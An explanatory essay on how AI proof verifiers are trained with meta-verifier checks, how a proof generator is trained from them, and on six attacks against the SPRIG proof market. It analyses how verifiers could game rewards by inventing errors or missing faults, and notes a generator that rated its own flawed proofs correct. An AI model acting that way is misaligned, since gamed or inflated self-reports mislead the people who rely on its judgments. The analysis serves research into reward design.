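The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If the mathematician's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

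R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its answer has the required format.

This reward discourages some false alarms, since a verifier that gives a perfect proof a score of 0 earns nothing. But suppose a proof has a fatal error in step 7. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 2 earns the full reward. In a dispute protocol, the same verifier would challenge step 2 and lose, and the flawed proof could be accepted.

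Mathematicians therefore scored a set of critiques too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to score critiques the same way. It gives a critique 0 if all the reported faults are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all are right, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the critique is badly worded or the score it assigns doesn't match the faults. The verifier's reward is then R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The table shows the rewards if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

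| Correct score | Verifier's report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real fatal error, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Only an invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | The real minor fault and an invented one, score 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Only an invented error, score 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

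The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only R_score penalises a verifier for missing a fault. When a proof has one minor fault, a verifier that misses it therefore earns 0.5, the same as one that finds it and invents another.

After this training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced both the quality figures and the training reward, so some of the gain could reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

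The scoring rules can also produce objections that a research mathematician would consider unjustified. A solution can't score 1 if it relies on a published theorem without proving it, although research papers routinely do this.

### The training loop

Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a proof generator, then used the generator's proofs to improve the verifier:

1. The verifier trains on scored proofs, with the meta-verifier checking its critiques.
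2. The generator starts from the verifier's weights. It learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly, and to assess its own proofs.
3. The verifier examines each new proof several times. The meta-verifier examines every critique that reports a fault, also several times, and the critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
4. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no check confirms any fault, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.
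5. The next verifier trains on these scores.

The generator's reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times the reward for the self-assessment. If a proof is fatally flawed, the generator receives 0.24 for accurately describing the flaw and nothing for rating the proof perfect. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults in them.

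In the last two rounds, automatic scores completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the verifier was evidently good enough to train a strong generator. For each fully solved problem, the final proof had passed 64 separate checks. A correct proof would rarely pass all 64 if the verifier often reported nonexistent flaws, although the search could try hundreds of versions before one passed.

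### Who checks the last critic

The meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so could any model added to check it. Shao and colleagues stop at the meta-verifier because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. To confirm that step 7 of a proof divides by zero, for example, a reader needs to check only that step and whatever it relies on. The meta-verifier learned from scores given by mathematicians, so the chain of critics initially ends with people.

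This argument doesn't cover unreported errors. If the verifier examines a proof several times and misses the same error each time, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that error. The finished model also writes proofs, criticises them and checks the critiques, so the same blind spot can affect all three tasks.

Several papers from 2026 judge critiques against known errors or answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives the meta-verifier a list of the errors in each proof and tells it not to grade the proof independently. The meta-verifier compares the verifier's complaints with the list to find errors the verifier missed or invented. Complaints about steps after the first fatal error don't count as false, since those steps may depend on that error.

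*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) considers critiques that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. It proposes giving a critique to a model, having the model revise its answer several times, and counting the correct revisions. A good critique should lead to more correct revisions, but a strong model might also correct itself despite a bad critique, so the count measures critique quality only indirectly.

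*ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to whether criticism improved its answer:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 |

These numbers determine how confident the model should be before it changes an answer. Even if it always replaces a wrong answer with the correct one, changing an answer is worthwhile only if the first answer has more than about a 59% chance of being wrong. If it finds the correct answer only half the time, the threshold rises to about 74%. An unfounded objection to a correct answer is therefore penalized, unlike in a debate where the critic only has to win.

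All three methods need either a list of known errors or a known answer, and an open problem has neither, so a person or a formal proof checker has to make the final check on the critic.

### Six attacks on SPRIG

Training can't remove false alarms if the person running the model wants them. SPRIG, the market for mathematical proofs, has to deal with such people because anyone can take part anonymously. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* describes six attacks and suggests defences, but doesn't test them. The paper predates language models that can write plausible proofs cheaply, but readers can infer from SPRIG's rules how such models would affect each defence.

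A "carpet-bomber" disputes every statement in a proof and hopes that nobody can answer all the disputes in time. The suggested defence is to give provers longer deadlines and avoid bounties that are small compared with the stake. With a stake of 20 and bounties of 5, disputing ten statements is profitable only if at least seven go unanswered. If proofs are easy to generate, the prover can answer all ten disputes and collect 50 in bounties. Easy text generation hardly helps the attacker, because a dispute only has to name a statement and still requires a bounty.

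A "nitpicker" is a challenger that keeps asking for more detail until the dispute reaches machine level, perhaps to get its own version of the result accepted first. Bounties make each question cost something, and a prover can reduce the number of levels by dividing the proof into lemmas of similar difficulty. Formal proofs that are easy to produce also help, because SPRIG allows a machine-level answer to a dispute anywhere in the tree. A single formal proof can then end the questioning if it is short enough.

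An "evasive prover" surrounds one false or unproved lemma with intricate but sound ones, so that challengers dispute the sound ones and lose their bounties. The paper recommends high stakes, long deadlines for challengers, and limits on a proof's length and number of levels. AI models weaken this defence because they can easily produce any number of sound lemmas as decoys. A challenger who can't tell which statement is bad needs the stake to exceed the bounties lost on the sound ones. With bounties of 5, the stake must be above 45 for ten statements and above 245 for fifty. The limit on length therefore becomes more important as decoys become easier to produce.

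A "sandbagger" floods a dispute with answers, hoping challengers can't refute them all. The defence is to require a substantial stake for every answer and give challengers enough time. A model that can write a hundred plausible answers in a minute weakens this defence unless reading them also becomes much less work. If an expert has to spend $50 of time on each answer and can earn only $5 by refuting it, nobody will read them. The stake has to cover that $50, even if the answer took almost no work to write.

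A "misleader" disputes its own claim under another name. It may answer its own disputes convincingly to discourage other challengers, or delay the answers until the last moment so that others think somebody has already found the flaw and will win the stake. The paper suggests the same defence as against the sandbagger, but the misleader pays the bounties to itself, so higher bounties mainly require it to lock up more money. Models make the attack easier by supplying the suspicious-looking lemmas and the answers. One of SPRIG's optional rules divides the stake among the first few successful challengers, which would help against delayed answers because challengers who arrive later could still win a share.

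A "plagiarist" copies another prover's answers to claim the bounty. Suppose Alice has posted a proof and somebody disputes a statement in it. Charlie, who understands none of the mathematics, immediately replies that the statement follows from itself. When challengers ask him for details, he waits for Alice's answer and copies it. Alice can defend herself by answering first, then asking Charlie the same question and answering it herself. She gets her own bounty back, and Charlie's claim can't become valid before hers. To prevent copying before the blockchain records an answer, provers first post an encrypted version and reveal the text later. The defence still works against a model that can instantly paraphrase a stolen proof, because the defence relies on the order of the posts, not their wording.

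### How long an attacker can delay a claim

SPRIG's deadlines and its limit on levels also cap the delay. Suppose a proof has nine levels and every deadline is a week. The claim stands after one week if nobody disputes it. A nitpicker can wait almost a week before each of its nine questions, which delays acceptance to the ninth week even if the prover always answers at once. If the prover also needs a week for each answer, the process takes up to 18 weeks.

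Disputing more statements adds to the prover's workload but doesn't extend the maximum delay, because each dispute has its own clock and all the clocks run at the same time. The maximum delay depends on depth. Shorter deadlines would reduce the delay, but more provers with valid proofs would run out of time.

The halving procedure for computations also limits how long a dispute can last. A dispute over a million steps takes twenty rounds, so at one day per round it ends within twenty days. If a protocol handled challengers one after another, an attacker could add twenty days of delay with each new deposit. Handling all the disputes at once avoids this. In an optimistic rollup, the time for the dispute is added to the usual week for objections.

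### What a deposit deters

In the nine-level example, the nitpicker loses nine bounties of 5, or 45 in total. Whether that loss deters the nitpicker depends on how much the delay is worth to it.

For a single dispute, let σ be the stake, β the bounty, c the cost of checking the claim and p the probability that it is wrong. If the dispute always reveals the truth, the challenger's average gain is

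pσ − (1 − p)β − c,

which is positive only if p is greater than (β + c)/(σ + β). With a stake of 20, a bounty of 5 and a checking cost of 1, the threshold is 6/25, or 24%. If the challenger has already paid for the check when it decides, the threshold is 20%.

Suppose only 10% of the claims a model disputes are wrong. On average, it wins 2 in stakes, loses 4.5 in bounties and spends 1 on checking, for a net loss of 3.5 per dispute. An operator who wants to make money will stop or improve the model. An operator who knows about the losses and keeps running it unchanged must be gaining more than 3.5 per dispute in some other way, such as from the delay that disputes cause.

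Cheaper models make the deposit more important. With a deposit, the chance of error at which disputing a claim becomes profitable falls only from 24% to 20% if checking costs nothing. Without a deposit, it would fall from 5% to zero, and a challenger could profitably dispute every claim that had any chance of being wrong.

A deposit can deter a delay only if losing it costs more than the delay is worth. If delaying a correct claim is worth 50 to a rival, a bounty of 5 won't stop the rival. A bounty of 50 would, but with a stake of 20 it would raise the threshold for honest challengers to about 73%. Raising the stake to 200 lowers the threshold to about 20%, but also keeps out more valid proofs.

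### Correct challengers who stay silent

Deposits also discourage people who are right to have doubts. With a threshold of 24%, a reader who thinks a claim has a 15% chance of being wrong won't dispute it. If that estimate is accurate, 150 of every 1,000 such claims are wrong, and this reader disputes none of them.

Other readers are confident there is an error but can't afford to dispute it. Somebody who is 90% sure would gain 16.5 on average from a dispute, but must deposit 5 to start one. Continuing the dispute to lower levels takes more deposits, and the money may be locked up for months. SPRIG lets participants sell their position if they need the money sooner.

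It also has an optional rule that lets several people share a bounty. If a reader contributes 1 and others add 4, the reader receives a fifth of any winnings. But the first contribution shows everybody which statement looks doubtful, so a richer participant could then post the full bounty alone and take the whole stake. And if nobody joins before the deadline, the dispute never starts.

Another optional rule lowers the bounty for proofs with many statements. With a stake of 20 and a bounty of 1 instead of 5, a challenger who knows that one of ten statements is false, but not which, can dispute them all and gain 11. But a challenger who disputes all ten statements of a correct proof would also gain 11 if the prover failed to answer just one of the disputes in time.
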